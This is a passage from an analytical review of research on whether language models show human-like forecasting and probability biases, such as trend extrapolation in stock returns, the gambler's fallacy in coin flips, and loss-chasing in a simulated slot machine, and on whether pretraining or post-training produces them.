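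The correct answer depends heavily on the persistence, ρ. If the latest month was one point above average, the expected total effect over the next six months is ρ + ρ² + ρ³ + ρ⁴ + ρ⁵ + ρ⁶ points.

| Persistence | Effect on the best six-month forecast (points) | GPT-4o's weight on the latest month |
|---|---|---|
| −0.9 | −0.2 | 5.9 |
| −0.6 | −0.4 | 6.3 |
| −0.3 | −0.2 | 6.8 |
| 0 | 0 | 6.4 |
| 0.3 | +0.4 | 6.7 |
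| 0.6 | +1.4 | 6.5 |
| 0.9 | +4.2 | 6.6 |

GPT-4o's weight hardly changes with persistence. Chen and colleagues conclude that, like people, it overreacts more when persistence is low. Its error is larger at low persistence, but the same would be true of any forecaster who ignored persistence entirely. Unlike people, GPT-4o apparently did not adjust to persistence at all.

Two features of the test make this result less damning. Twelve numbers are too few to tell a persistence of 0 from one of 0.3, and a model that can only answer up, down or no change has little room to give a stronger forecast. But a series with a persistence of −0.9 swings back and forth almost every month, while one with 0.9 drifts slowly, so a forecaster who looked at the pattern should have treated them differently.

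### Forecasts in percentages

Unlike a ranking, a percentage forecast shows how large a difference the model expects. Gao and colleagues asked Qwen3-32B (April 2025), the open model they used in their experiment with simulated series, to forecast next month's return for companies in the S&P 500. It received the previous 12 monthly returns without names or dates, and made almost 52,000 forecasts covering 2016 to 2024.

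The model raised its forecast by 3.9 points for every 10 points a stock had gained in the latest month, a weight of 0.394. It gave the month before a weight of 0.111 and most earlier months between 0.02 and 0.04, whereas a simple average of the 12 returns would give each 0.083. Actual returns were about 0.5 points lower for every 10 points gained. Past returns explained 63 percent of the variation in the model's forecasts but less than 1 percent of the variation in actual returns. Stocks with forecasts 10 points higher than others did about 0.7 points worse.

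Qwen3-32B's mean forecast of 1.1 percent a month matched the mean return, but GPT-4o was too optimistic on average. Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4o up to ten years of a stock's monthly returns and asked it to forecast the next month's return. They did this for 500 cases from between 1926 and 2023, taking ten stocks of different sizes in each of 50 random months. The 485 usable forecasts averaged 2.0 percent, while the returns in the prompts averaged 1.38 percent and the actual returns 1.12 percent. Compounded over a year, 2.0 percent a month is 27 percent and 1.38 percent is 18 percent.

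The difference between the forecasts and the past returns is too large to be chance, but the difference between the forecasts and the actual returns could be, because monthly returns vary so much. GPT-4o almost never forecast a negative return, even for stocks that had lost money over ten years. This looks like bias but is sensible, because ten years of returns are a poor guide to a stock's true average, and investors would hardly hold shares they expected to lose money on. A careful forecaster would also pull such forecasts up toward the market's average, but GPT-4o pulled them toward a figure that was too high.

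The model did much worse when Chen and colleagues asked it for the average monthly return over the next ten years. Its mean answer was 4.11 percent a month, or 62 percent a year, which is so high that it may have confused monthly with yearly returns.

### The range of outcomes

GPT-4o also gave a low estimate, which the return should fall below 10 percent of the time, and a high estimate, which it should exceed 10 percent of the time. The range between them should have contained 80 percent of actual returns, but it contained 69 percent. The range between the 10th and 90th percentiles of the returns in the prompt would have contained 78 percent. Actual returns were above GPT-4o's range 19 percent of the time and below it 11 percent of the time.

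GPT-4o's low figure averaged −10.8 percent, almost the same as the −10.7 percent in the historical data. Its high figure averaged 10.3 percent, compared with 14.1 percent historically, so it underestimated the best months. The model's range was roughly symmetric around zero, although individual stocks have more large gains than large losses. GPT-4o's own average forecast was a gain of 2 percent, which was too high.

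People do far worse on a similar question. In a survey of chief financial officers that Chen and colleagues use for comparison, the market's return fell within the executives' 80 percent ranges only 36 percent of the time. The executives' task was somewhat different, because they forecast the whole market and did so without a list of past returns.

The shortfall may also be smaller than it appears from the 69 percent figure. The first version of the paper (Chen, Green and colleagues, 2024) used 10,000 cases from 100 months, and 76.9 percent of outcomes fell within GPT-4o's range, compared with 79.0 percent for the range based on historical percentiles. Stocks tend to rise and fall together, so a sample of only 50 months can easily contain too many good months. Forecasts were optimistic in both versions, averaging 2.2 percent in the first.

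### Price charts and return charts

In an earlier experiment, people expected higher returns when they saw a line chart of prices than when they saw a bar chart of returns, and also when they were asked for a return instead of a price. Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-4o on the same 500 cases, using charts of the last 12 months.

The wording of the question made little difference to GPT-4o's forecasts, but the type of chart had a large effect, in the opposite direction from its effect on people. Forecasts were 1.76 percentage points a month higher with return charts than with price charts, almost three times the 0.6 points by which GPT-4o's forecasts exceeded the historical average in the main test. With price charts, the forecasts fell below the historical average, so whether they are optimistic depends on the type of chart.

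Framing affects both people and GPT-4o, but they err in opposite directions, which counts against the idea that the model simply inherited the human bias. *ChatGPT's Stock Return Biases*, Markus' Academy's summary of a January 2026 talk by Clifton Green, nonetheless lists framing among the human biases that the models share.

### Expectations from newspaper articles

Language models can also forecast the stock market from news instead of a series of numbers. In *Surveying Generative AI's Economic Expectations*, later retitled *The Ghost in the Machine*, Bybee (2023) gave GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT of November 2022, 300 sampled *Wall Street Journal* articles for each month from 1984 to 2021. The model classified the effect of each article's news on the S&P 500 as an increase, a decrease or uncertain, and chose uncertain 58 percent of the time. Bybee then subtracted the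 number of decreases from the number of increases and divided by the sum of the two.

The resulting index had a correlation of 0.59 with the survey of chief financial officers and about 0.35 with the monthly survey of individual investors. Human surveys correlate with each other about as strongly. The index also rose after good years for the market, and high values came before low returns, just as in the surveys.

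GPT-3.5 processed each article separately and did not receive the market's past returns, so the extrapolation in the index must have come from something else. Journalists write more cheerful articles after a good year, so a model that only recognised good news would produce an index that follows the market. Alternatively, the model might have learned to overreact to certain kinds of news. Bybee mentions both possibilities, and the correlation with surveys fits either. The experiments with lists of returns are better evidence that models themselves extrapolate, because the models receive the returns directly instead of journalists' articles.

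### Lookahead bias

Most of these forecasts concern the past, so the models' training data may include the outcomes, a problem researchers call lookahead bias. For example, on 28 July 2020 Kodak announced a government loan of $765 million to make drug ingredients, and the next day its shares traded up about 318 percent. A model trained on later articles could appear to forecast the jump from the announcement because it had memorized what happened.

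Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025) developed a way to measure lookahead bias in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*. They gave Meta's Llama 3.3 70B (December 2024) only a company's name, its ticker symbol and a date, and asked whether the share price had gone up or down that day. The model could also answer "unknown". For Kodak on 29 July 2020, it gave "up" a probability of 0.9999. The recall score is the sum of the probabilities of "up" and "down". The average score was well above zero for the years covered by the model's training data, which ended in December 2023, and fell almost to zero after that.

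The recall score shows how much of a model's apparent skill comes from memory. When Llama forecast next-day returns from news headlines, each step up in its forecast went with a return 0.21 percentage points higher. This increase was about a third larger where the recall score was one standard deviation higher. In 2024, after the training data ended, recall no longer made a detectable difference. Researchers can therefore check for lookahead bias in old data instead of waiting years for enough new returns.

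Removing names and dates makes recall harder. Articles rarely list 12 consecutive weekly returns of one company, so a model is unlikely to recognise them. The S&P 500's monthly returns are easier to recognise because they appear in many places, and a fall of more than 20 percent in one month is enough to identify October 1987. The recall score requires a company and a date, so researchers cannot apply it directly to anonymous lists. They could instead ask the model which stock and period a list came from.

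Memory is unlikely to explain the extrapolation. A model that remembered the outcomes would have made better forecasts rather than putting the most weight on a week that predicted nothing, so lookahead bias would tend to hide the error. Chen and colleagues also built new ranking contests from 2023 and 2024. A 10-point higher return in the latest week raised a stock by 2.3 places in the months before GPT-4o's training data ended and by 2.6 places in the months after. Bybee ran a similar check on articles published after GPT-3.5's training period, and the index still correlated with the surveys.

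### Newer models with access to news

None of the models in these experiments is newer than 2025, and most investors who use AI now have access to systems that can search for information. *Can Language Models Learn to Forecast Stock Prices?* (2026) tests frontier models in a setting closer to what these investors use. The model gets an S&P 500 stock and a date, retrieves market data and news available by then, and forecasts the return. The forecasts were much smaller than the actual movements, with a median ratio of forecast to actual movement between 0.14 and 0.44, depending on the model.

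Good forecasts of returns should be small, although the paper treats the small size of these forecasts as a weakness. If a forecaster can explain a share R² of the variation in returns, the best forecasts are about √R² times as large as the actual movements. That ratio is 0.14 for a forecaster who can explain 2 percent of the variation and 0.44 for one who can explain 19 percent, which would be extraordinary for stock returns. Some of these forecasts may therefore still be too large. Qwen3-32B's forecasts from past returns were about half as large as actual returns, when past returns justified a ratio below one tenth.

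The ratio measures the size of the forecasts, not their direction, so it cannot show whether frontier models still favour recent winners. Chen and colleagues' ranking contest would test this quickly, since it needs only a grid of returns from after a model's training data ends.

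## Coin flips and streaks: the gambler's fallacy and the hot hand

Investors mostly expect a run of gains to continue, and GPT-4o relied on last week's gains even more than people did when it ranked stocks. With a fair coin, however, people often expect a run of heads to end. Coin flips can therefore help show whether a model has absorbed human beliefs or only learned to extend recent trends. After a run of heads, the first kind of model would expect tails, while the second would favour another head. Stock returns can't separate the two, because both would expect a rising share to keep rising.

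### Producing, predicting and betting

Researchers use three tasks to study streaks. They may ask someone to make up a sequence that looks like flips of a fair coin. They may show a sequence and ask what comes next, either as a guess or as a probability. Or they may offer a bet and record which outcome people back or how much they stake.

An error looks different in each task. People who make up flips are in error if they switch between heads and tails much more or much less than half the time. Rabin pointed out that, with a fair coin, a stated probability can reveal an error but a single guess cannot. Bet sizes are the hardest to interpret, because a gambler may bet more after a loss to win the money back, without believing that a win is due.

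A person can make up a sequence with too few streaks and still know that the chance of heads is 50 percent. Producing a sequence and predicting the next flip are more closely linked in a language model, because the model writes a sequence by predicting one flip at a time.

### A bingo cage, an analyst and a share

Rao and Hastie tested whether people's expectations depend on the source of a sequence. Each participant watched 18 sequences of eight outcomes and predicted the ninth. Six of the sequences ended in a streak of two to seven identical outcomes. Some participants believed the outcomes were red and blue balls from a mechanical bingo cage, others quarterly gains and losses in an analyst's portfolio, and others quarterly rises and falls in a company's share price.

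In one pair of experiments, Rao and Hastie did not tell participants how often each outcome occurred. Most people expected streaks to continue, whether the source was a cage of balls, an analyst or a share, and each extra outcome in a streak raised their probability of another by about 5 percentage points. Expecting repetition is reasonable here. A forecaster who started with a uniform prior and saw seven red balls and one blue drawn from a cage of unknown contents would put the chance of red at 80 percent. A minority expected repetition less as streaks grew longer: 20 percent for the cage, 14 percent for the analyst and 7 percent for the share.

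In another pair, Rao and Hastie told everyone that each outcome occurred exactly half the time. Participants watching the cage now put the chance of repetition below 50 percent at every streak length, although they had passed a quiz showing they knew each ball went back into the cage before the next draw. Participants watching the analyst or the share still raised their estimates as streaks grew, and went above 50 percent from a streak of four. They apparently trusted the stated rate less when a person or a market produced the outcomes.

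The answer format also mattered. When participants had to choose an outcome instead of giving a percentage, only 20 to 30 percent of those watching the half-red, half-blue cage predicted that the streak would continue. For the analyst and the share, about half predicted that it would continue after streaks of five or more.

The expectation of a reversal seems to be learned. In the earlier research that Rao and Hastie review, very young children expect streaks to continue, the gambler's fallacy appears in elementary school, and it is most common among college students. Adults under time pressure are also more likely to predict repetition than reversal.

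### Guesses against stated probabilities

Xiang, Dorst and Gershman (2025), in *On the Robustness and Provenance of the Gambler's Fallacy*, showed independent draws of coloured balls to 750 people. Participants who guessed the next colour tended to expect a reversal, but stated probabilities showed no such tendency. The guesses also favoured reversal more than they would have if people had guessed each colour in proportion to the probability they gave it. Xiang and colleagues concluded that the fallacy arises when people decide on a guess, not when they reason about chances.

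Two reanalyses dispute this. Van den Berg, Doroc and colleagues (2026), in *Replication Report*, reproduced the original results, then looked only at how people responded to the last ball. Participants gave a lower probability to the colour that had just appeared, and the effect grew with the length of the streak. *A Gambler's Fallacy for Probability Judgments when Event Sequences Are Truly Random* also finds strong evidence of the fallacy in stated probabilities, and fits both kinds of answer reasonably well with a version of Rabin and Vayanos's model. All three papers use data from the same 750 people, so the dispute is about method. The fallacy probably does affect stated probabilities, though less than it affects guesses, as Rao and Hastie also found.

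Bradley (2024), in *Factors Affecting Perceptions of Random Events*, found a sharper contrast between people's bets and their estimates. He told 201 people that a coin was fair, showed them 14 flips and asked about the 15th. In some questions they bet on heads or tails, with slightly different prizes for each, and in others they estimated how often heads would come up. When the flips appeared as text, each head among the last four made people about 5 points less likely to bet on heads. Their estimates rose by about 1.6 points for each head among the middle four flips and hardly responded to the last four.

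Bradley describes this as the gambler's fallacy in people's bets and the hot-hand fallacy in their probability estimates. But the evidence for hot-hand belief is thin, because the estimates depended more on heads in the middle of the sequence than on recent ones. Participants seem to have doubted that the coin was fair and used all the flips to judge it. The effect was also small, and about a fifth of the participants answered 50 percent every time. Showing the flips as a graph instead of text made no significant difference.

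Comparing a model with people therefore requires asking both the same question. A model that guesses tails while stating a 50 percent chance would behave much as people do in Xiang and colleagues' original description.

### Sequences that models write

*In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences* (Bigelow, Lubana and colleagues, 2023) was the first detailed work on language models and coin flips, and it used models from the GPT-3.5 generation. When asked to simulate coins with a stated probability of tails, the newest models could produce random-looking sequences. When the prompt already contained enough repetitions of a simple pattern such as heads, tails, tails, the models switched abruptly from random-looking flips to copying it. Asked whether a sequence came from a random process, GPT-3.5 went abruptly from a confident yes to a confident no as the pattern continued, whereas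 a forecaster who weighed both explanations would have shifted gradually.

Van Koevering and Kleinberg (2024), in *Heads, Tails, and AI Fails*, compared six models from 2023 and 2024 with people and with a fair coin. They asked the models for single flips and for sequences of 20, at temperatures from 0 to 1.5. More than 94 percent of the models' sequences began with heads, compared with about 80 percent of people's. People start with heads 87 percent of the time when the instructions mention heads first and 67 percent when they mention tails first. Several models shifted in the opposite direction. Qwen 2.5, a small Chinese model, started with heads 47 percent of the time when the prompt mentioned heads first and 91 percent when it mentioned tails first.

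Van Koevering and Kleinberg then counted alternations. Eight flips contain seven pairs of neighbours, so a fair coin alternates 3.5 times on average. People alternate about 60 percent of the time, or 4.2 times. Most of the models averaged about 5, even at high temperatures, and GPT-4 at a temperature of zero often alternated heads and tails on every flip. Almost none of the models wrote three heads in a row, which should happen about twice in 20 fair flips. GPT-3.5 was the exception, and it sometimes wrote five or more identical outcomes in a row.

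The sequences were also easier to predict than people's. Van Koevering and Kleinberg fitted a regression to predict each flip from the previous seven. Its mean squared error would be 0.25 for a fair coin. The best predictions of human sequences have an error slightly above 0.24, while the error for one version of Llama 3 was 0.149. A forecaster who is right with probability q, and always states q as the probability, has an error of q(1 − q). These errors therefore correspond to predicting about 60 percent of flips correctly in people's sequences and 82 percent in Llama 3's.

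The models so far seem to exaggerate human biases, but a result from Llama 3 fits that description less well. It began 97 percent of its sequences with heads, tails, heads, heads, which a fair coin produces 6 percent of the time. This looks more like a memorized opening than a bias about chance, although it did not appear in the next version, Llama 3.1.

The other result came from changing only how the model wrote its answer. When Llama 3 listed its flips with spaces between the letters, its alternation rate was 0.649, close to the human figure. When Van Koevering and Kleinberg asked for one string without spaces, the rate fell to 0.382, so the sequences had too many streaks instead of too few. Llama 3.1's rate also fell, from 0.647 to 0.384, while GPT-4's fell less, from 0.682 to 0.597. If the alternation came from a belief that heads and tails should balance, removing the spaces should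 not have reversed it in the Llama models.

### Predicting the next flip

Van Koevering and Kleinberg also gave models the beginning of a sequence and recorded the probability each model assigned to heads on the next flip. They told every model except Gemma 2, an open model from Google, that the coin was fair.

| Flips so far | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Llama 3 | Llama 3.1 | Gemma 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
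| 1 head | 0.37 | 0.00 | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| 2 heads | 0.32 | 0.00 | 0.43 | 0.38 | 0.72 |
| 3 heads | 0.38 | 0.00 | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.39 |
| 4 heads | 0.57 | 0.00 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.27 |
| 1 tail | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| 2 tails | 0.69 | 1.00 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.70 |
| 3 tails | 0.57 | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.43 |
| 4 tails | 0.53 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.21 |

A belief about streaks should treat heads and tails alike, so a model that predicts a reversal after four heads should also predict one after four tails. Only the two GPT models come close to this symmetry. GPT-4 predicted a reversal with almost complete certainty after a single flip, far beyond anything people do. GPT-3.5 favoured a reversal after one to three identical flips but not after four, which loosely resembles Rabin's biased observer, who expects reversals early in a run and continuation later. Llama 3 and Llama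 3.1 favoured heads after four heads but did not clearly favour tails after four tails. Gemma 2 favoured tails after four heads and after four tails. Each result comes from one short prompt, and these patterns are better described as quirks of particular models than as a gambler's fallacy.

A forecaster who doesn't know a coin's bias should learn about it from the flips. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) tested whether seven open models do this, using Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. Each model saw 100 flips one at a time and, after each, predicted the next by choosing between heads and tails. Samanta and colleagues took the probability the model gave to the heads option as its belief. They also rotated the order of the options so that a preference for the one listed first would cancel out.

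The benchmark starts from a uniform prior. After t flips with h heads, the probability that the next flip is heads is (h + 1)/(t + 2), which gives 6/7 after five heads in a row. After 75 heads in 100 flips, the prediction should therefore be 76/102, or about 75 percent. Samanta and colleagues tested models on coins with true probabilities of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. The models' predictions moved in the right direction as flips accumulated, and the larger models' predictions differed more clearly between the three coins. Smaller models often stayed too close to 50 percent, while larger ones often moved too far toward 0 or 100 percent.

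The larger models' extreme predictions, which Samanta and colleagues treat as overconfidence, may instead result from the task. If a coin lands heads 75 percent of the time, the best guess for the next flip is always heads, so a model that picks heads with a probability near 1 is guessing as well as possible. Its choice shows which side it rates as more likely, but not how much more likely. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) avoids this problem by asking for the probability of heads as a whole-number percentage in one question and the expected number of heads in the next 100 tosses in two others. For a coin with a fixed but unknown bias, all three questions have the same correct answer.

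The smaller models' predictions also sometimes changed noticeably when they received all the flips in one prompt instead of one per turn. This difference shrank as the models got larger, but the predictions were still poorly calibrated.

### Choosing at random

Some tasks give the model the right probabilities and ask it only to act on them. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) told six current models to choose one of two letters with a given probability, for example J with probability 1/2 and F otherwise. Three open models, Gemma 4, Qwen3.8 and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, could answer either immediately or after reasoning. The other three, Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, always reasoned first.

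When the probability was 1/2 and the open models answered without reasoning, they chose the letter named in the instruction 67 to 81 percent of the time. Reasoning did not remove the bias. Haiku chose the named letter 63 percent of the time and Luna 84 percent. Gemini chose it 35 percent of the time when it came first in the list and 67 percent when it came second, which averaged to 51 percent.

When one letter was likelier than the other, the models mostly picked it every time. Gemma 4 did so in all 23,040 of its immediate answers. Reasoning made the choices more rigid, and Qwen3.8's average error across nine target probabilities rose from 9.1 to 18.4 percentage points. People asked to predict such outcomes tend to spread their guesses in proportion to the probabilities, so the models' error differed from the human one.

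In these tests each choice was made in a separate conversation, so the model had no streak to react to. Foster also had the models make ten choices in a row with their earlier choices listed in the prompt. At a probability of 1/2, five of the six models then switched letters between 80 and 99 percent of the time, whereas independent choices would switch half the time. Nemotron switched 41 percent of the time. Current models therefore still alternate too much, as older ones did, at least when the prompt includes their earlier choices.

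All 48 of Gemma 4's sequences and 46 of Qwen3.8's also contained exactly five of each letter, which independent choices would produce in about 12 sequences out of 48. Drawing all ten balls from Rabin's urn without replacement would give the same even split, but a switching rate of only 5/9, or 56 percent. The models therefore alternated more than an even split alone would explain.

Foster's other experiment was a game in which one player wins more by matching the opponent's choice and the opponent wins more by mismatching. In equilibrium, the matching player should choose each option half the time, even if one offers a much larger prize, because the opponent can exploit any other mix. When Foster made one prize eight times the basic amount, the six models, which reasoned before answering, chose the option with that prize in 95 to 99.7 percent of replies. In an earlier experiment, 96 percent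 of people did the same.

This looks like an error that models share with humans, but their written reasoning complicates the comparison. In a sample of replies that Foster read, Gemma 4 (all 16 replies) and Qwen3.8 (all 12) worked out the equilibrium probabilities, then justified picking one option anyway. When Foster offered a tool that returns random numbers, all six models used it in nearly every letter-choosing task, and the average error fell from between 15 and 19 percentage points to 3 or less. In the game, several models often ignored it.

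### Betting on a slot machine

Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, had six models play a simulated slot machine. The machine paid three times the bet 30 percent of the time, so each dollar bet lost 10 cents on average. Every game began with $100, and the model could stop at any point. In half the games each bet was $10, and in the other half the model chose its own bets, from $5 to $100. All six models went bankrupt more often when they chose their bets. The bankruptcy rate rose from 0.4 to 72 percent for Llama 3.1 8B and from 3 to 48 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

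Lee and colleagues measured how the stake, as a share of the remaining balance, changed after each result. When models chose their own stakes, this share rose by an average of 58 percent after one loss and 28 percent after one win. The average counts every fall as zero, so any variation in stakes looks like escalation, and these figures alone don't establish that models chase losses or bet more after wins. A model that staked either 10 or 20 percent of its balance at random each round would show an average rise of 25 percent after both wins and losses.

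Losses also shrink the balance, so the same bet becomes a larger share of it. A model that stakes $30 of its $100, loses and stakes $30 again has raised its share from 30 to 43 percent, which counts as a rise of 43 percent. After a win, the same $30 would be a smaller share, and the fall would count as zero. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the share can rise mechanically and treat it as a measure of exposure to risk. This measure cannot show whether a model believed that a win was due.

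Lee and colleagues searched the models' explanations for certain phrases and found that, in five of the six models, talk of recovering losses was more common when the models set their own stakes. Talk of patterns and streaks rose in four models but fell in Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B, the two that went bankrupt most often. If a belief about streaks were driving the worst betting, one would expect such talk to rise in those two.

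The scan is imprecise, though. In one reply, GPT-4.1 mini wrote that it might be tempting to bet more to recover losses, then warned that this could use up its funds. The reply still matched the list of loss-chasing phrases because it contained the word "recover". The prompts also told models how many losses in a row they had suffered, so models that mentioned a streak were partly repeating the prompt. When Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote that three losses suggested "a potential cold streak", it was describing a continuation of the losses, the opposite of the gambler's fallacy.

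In an additional experiment, Llama 3.1 8B went bankrupt in 5 percent of games when it had to keep its first stake and in 85 percent when it could choose a new one every round. With a fixed stake, it usually stopped after its first loss. This suggests that the bankruptcies stem from the model's decisions after a loss. A tendency to try to win back losses would explain this pattern without any mistaken belief about the odds.

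### Whether the source matters to a model

People forecast differently after a streak from a bingo cage than after the same streak from an analyst. In the nearest test with language models, Van Koevering and Kleinberg described the random process in eight ways, including coin flips, dice rolls, a random walk and the assignment of patients to a treatment or control group. All the models they tested alternated more than half the time under every description. The rate was highest for patients, reaching 0.80 for Llama 3.1, perhaps because clinical trials often deliberately balance their groups. The wording affected the rate, but all eight descriptions were of chance processes with even odds, and none involved a person's skill or a market.

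No study appears to have tested language models on Rao and Hastie's three sources. GPT-4 expected reversals from a coin and GPT-4o expected recent winners among stocks to keep winning, just as people might, but these were different models doing different tasks, so the results are hard to compare. GPT-4o also gave the latest figure the same weight whether the prompt called the numbers stock returns or cash flows. Llama 3 favoured heads after four heads despite being told that the coin was fair.

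The evidence that models' answers depend on format is much stronger. Removing the spaces between letters reversed the bias in two models, and listing the options in a different order changed current models' choices. People's answers also depend on whether they guess or state a probability, but Bradley's participants responded in much the same way to text and graphs.

Rao and Hastie's design could settle the question with few changes. A researcher would show a model the same eight outcomes, attributed to a cage, an analyst or a share, with the rate either unknown or fixed at 50 percent, and ask for a guess and a percentage. A model with human beliefs would expect reversals only from the cage with the 50 percent rate. The researcher should also run each prompt with and without separators between the outcomes. If that changes the forecasts more than replacing the cage with an analyst does, the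 model is responding to the format and not to a belief about where the streak came from.

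## Where the biases come from

Language models overextrapolate from lists of numbers and switch between heads and tails too often when they simulate coin flips. People make both errors, but a program that had learned nothing from human beliefs might make them too. These biases have four plausible sources, and each should produce different evidence.

| Possible source | What one would expect to find |
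|---|---|
| Talk about trends in the training text | The pretrained model already has the bias, and models extrapolate more if their training text contains more such talk |
| Post-training on human answers and ratings | The bias appears or grows when a developer turns a pretrained model into an assistant |
| A general habit of continuing patterns in the prompt | The error is the same whatever the numbers describe, but changes with their layout |
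| Reasonable inference from experience with trending series | The error shrinks as the forecaster receives more data |

Experiments have shown that pretraining shapes many of a model's biases and that post-training makes models avoid repetition more. No experiment has shown that models extrapolate because people do. Researchers infer this from the similarity between models' errors and people's, but the similarity is only partial, since GPT-4o responded to losses and chart types differently than people did.

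### Trend talk in the training text

Gao and colleagues trace the bias to the extrapolative language of financial writing. They argue that post-training does not remove it because that stage mainly changes the model's tone, safety and willingness to follow instructions. They also found that telling GPT-4o to avoid human biases did not stop it from extrapolating, so they conclude that the bias lies in the model's parameters.

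The bias is probably stored in the model's parameters, but that reveals little about its source. Pretraining and post-training both change the parameters, and a habit of continuing any list of numbers would be stored there too. Gao and colleagues removed most of the bias with further training, but this doesn't identify the source either, because new training can overwrite a habit regardless of what produced it.

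Their argument lacks a measured link between the training text and the forecasts. Someone would have to count how often writers in a training corpus expect trends to continue, then show that models trained on more of this writing extrapolate more. Gao and colleagues could not do this with Qwen3-32B because, as they point out, researchers usually have only the finished assistant. The closest evidence is Chen and colleagues' test with returns relabelled as cash flows, but it cannot show whether the extrapolation comes from business writing or from a general habit of continuing lists. A direct test would be to train two copies of a small model, one with market commentary in its training text and one without, and compare their forecasts for the same series.

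### Swapping the fine-tuning data

The best experiment on the two stages of training tested biases other than those about trends. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) separated the effects of pretraining from those of fine-tuning on example instructions and answers, usually the first step of post-training. The study used two open models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, whose developers had fine-tuned them on different examples. The fine-tuned models had different biases. In one test of belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable, T5 scored 0.50 and OLMo −0.32.

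Itzhak and colleagues fine-tuned each pretrained model three times on each set of examples, with different random seeds, and measured 32 biases. Each score compares answers to a neutral question with answers to a version with a biasing element. For anchoring, the neutral version asks how much to allocate to a purpose, and the other version first asks whether the allocation will be more than 74 percent. Scores run from −1 to 1, and a positive score means the model's answers shifted in the direction of the bias.

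The models' bias scores grouped more clearly by pretrained model than by fine-tuning examples, which suggests that the examples were not the main source of the biases. Itzhak and colleagues found the same pattern in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had fine-tuned on two shared datasets. The random seed made only a small difference.

This is good evidence that pretraining matters, but it doesn't show that the training text is the reason, because OLMo and T5 also differ in size and design. Itzhak and colleagues considered it too costly to pretrain the same model on different texts. Fine-tuning also mattered. On the three biases they scored before and after the original fine-tuning, both pretrained models started close to zero. After fine-tuning, OLMo's score on another test of belief bias rose from 0.00 to 0.53. Itzhak and colleagues think that pretraining leaves a latent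 tendency that fine-tuning brings out. The biases they describe, such as framing, anchoring and loss aversion, don't involve sequences, so the result may not apply to trends and streaks.

### What post-training adds

Bini and colleagues found that newer and larger models answered questions about preferences more like people but questions about beliefs more rationally. They suspect that answers about preferences became more human because developers of advanced models rely more on human ratings, and that answers about beliefs became more rational because more training data and computing power help a model better identify the statistical facts.

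They tested neither conjecture, and comparing their models can't easily separate the causes because a newer model usually has more data, a new design and new post-training. Meta, for example, trained Llama 2 on 1.8 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on over 15 trillion. The two Llama 3 models allow the cleanest comparison of size because they have similar designs and training data, but neither could process the charts in the forecasting experiment. The conjecture about beliefs also implies that extrapolation should fade in more advanced models, but it did not in Chen and colleagues' market test.

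A better test of post-training compares a base model, which has only been through pretraining, with assistants built on it. West and Potts (2025) did this in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, using the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1. They included Meta's own assistants and three others from the Tulu family, and asked each model for ten random whole numbers from 0 to 10.

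Ten fair draws contain 3.2 repeats of earlier numbers on average, and only about one set in 650 contains none. The base models most often produced three repeats, as a random process would, but every assistant most often produced none. The assistants were therefore closer to people, who also avoid repeats when they try to be random.

This effect can occur without human raters. One of the Tulu versions learned only from example answers, and its most common result was also zero repeats, although it stayed closer to the base model than the other assistants did. When West and Potts asked for a single number, the assistants strongly favoured 7, which is also people's favourite. The base models also chose 7 most often, but by a much smaller margin, so post-training seems to have exaggerated an existing preference.

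Bigelow and colleagues suggested two explanations for a similar result, that a GPT-3.5 model tends to avoid long runs of heads or tails. Internet text may contain sequences that people invented or selected because they look random, and fine-tuning may make it easier for a model to draw on them when a user asks for random flips. Alternatively, fine-tuning may make models avoid repetition of any kind, for reasons unrelated to beliefs about chance. A researcher could separate the two by asking assistants to invent a record of daily weather, in which runs of rain are normal. If models avoid repetition in general, they would break up those runs too.

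Bigelow and colleagues also found a simple rule that reproduces part of the GPT-3.5 model's behaviour. The chance of tails on the next flip is twice the stated probability of tails, minus the share of tails in the last five flips. For a fair coin with four tails in the last five flips, the rule gives a 2 × 0.5 − 0.8 = 0.2 chance of another tail. A person who expects a short run of flips to balance would behave in much the same way.

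When the prompt gave the probability of tails as 50 percent, the models mostly alternated heads and tails, but at 49 or 51 percent they did not. Such a sharp difference is hard to reconcile with a mistaken belief that heads and tails should balance out. The effect of post-training also varies. An early ChatGPT model showed no clear tendency to avoid long runs, and GPT-4 avoided them less than the GPT-3.5 model did.

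Nobody appears to have compared base models with assistants on number series or stock returns, so the results so far cover only the avoidance of repetition. The tendency to extrapolate trends could have a different source.

### Looking inside the coin flips

Van Koevering and Kleinberg ran several tests to find out why models switch too often between heads and tails. One possibility is that models copy flips from their training text. They searched about 2.1 million documents, mostly from web text and other collections used for training, for strings of at least ten H's and T's. They found 17, and 13 of those came from a statistics forum. They then counted shorter strings, mostly fragments of computer code, in six very large collections. An H followed another H between 62 and 81 percent of the time, so a model that copied these strings would write too many streaks of heads rather than switch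 too often.

The search is evidence against copying, and against Bigelow and colleagues' idea that the biases come from sequences people made up in web text, at least for flips written as H and T. It does not rule out human influence, because a search for strings of letters would miss other text that could affect how a model handles coin flips, such as a gambler's remark that red is due or a textbook's warning against thinking so.

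Van Koevering and Kleinberg also tested whether models recite memorized sequences. They took sequences that a model had written, kept only the first 4 or 10 flips, and asked the same model to finish them. The new endings matched the originals on 46 to 54 percent of flips, about what chance would give, and none matched completely.

The new endings did resemble the originals in how often pairs such as HT and HH occurred. Van Koevering and Kleinberg take this as a sign that models pick up the local pattern in the prompt and extend it. But a model that switches too often in everything it writes would produce the same resemblance without using the prompt. Extending a pattern also can't explain why GPT-4 predicted a switch with near certainty after a single flip, when there was no pattern yet.

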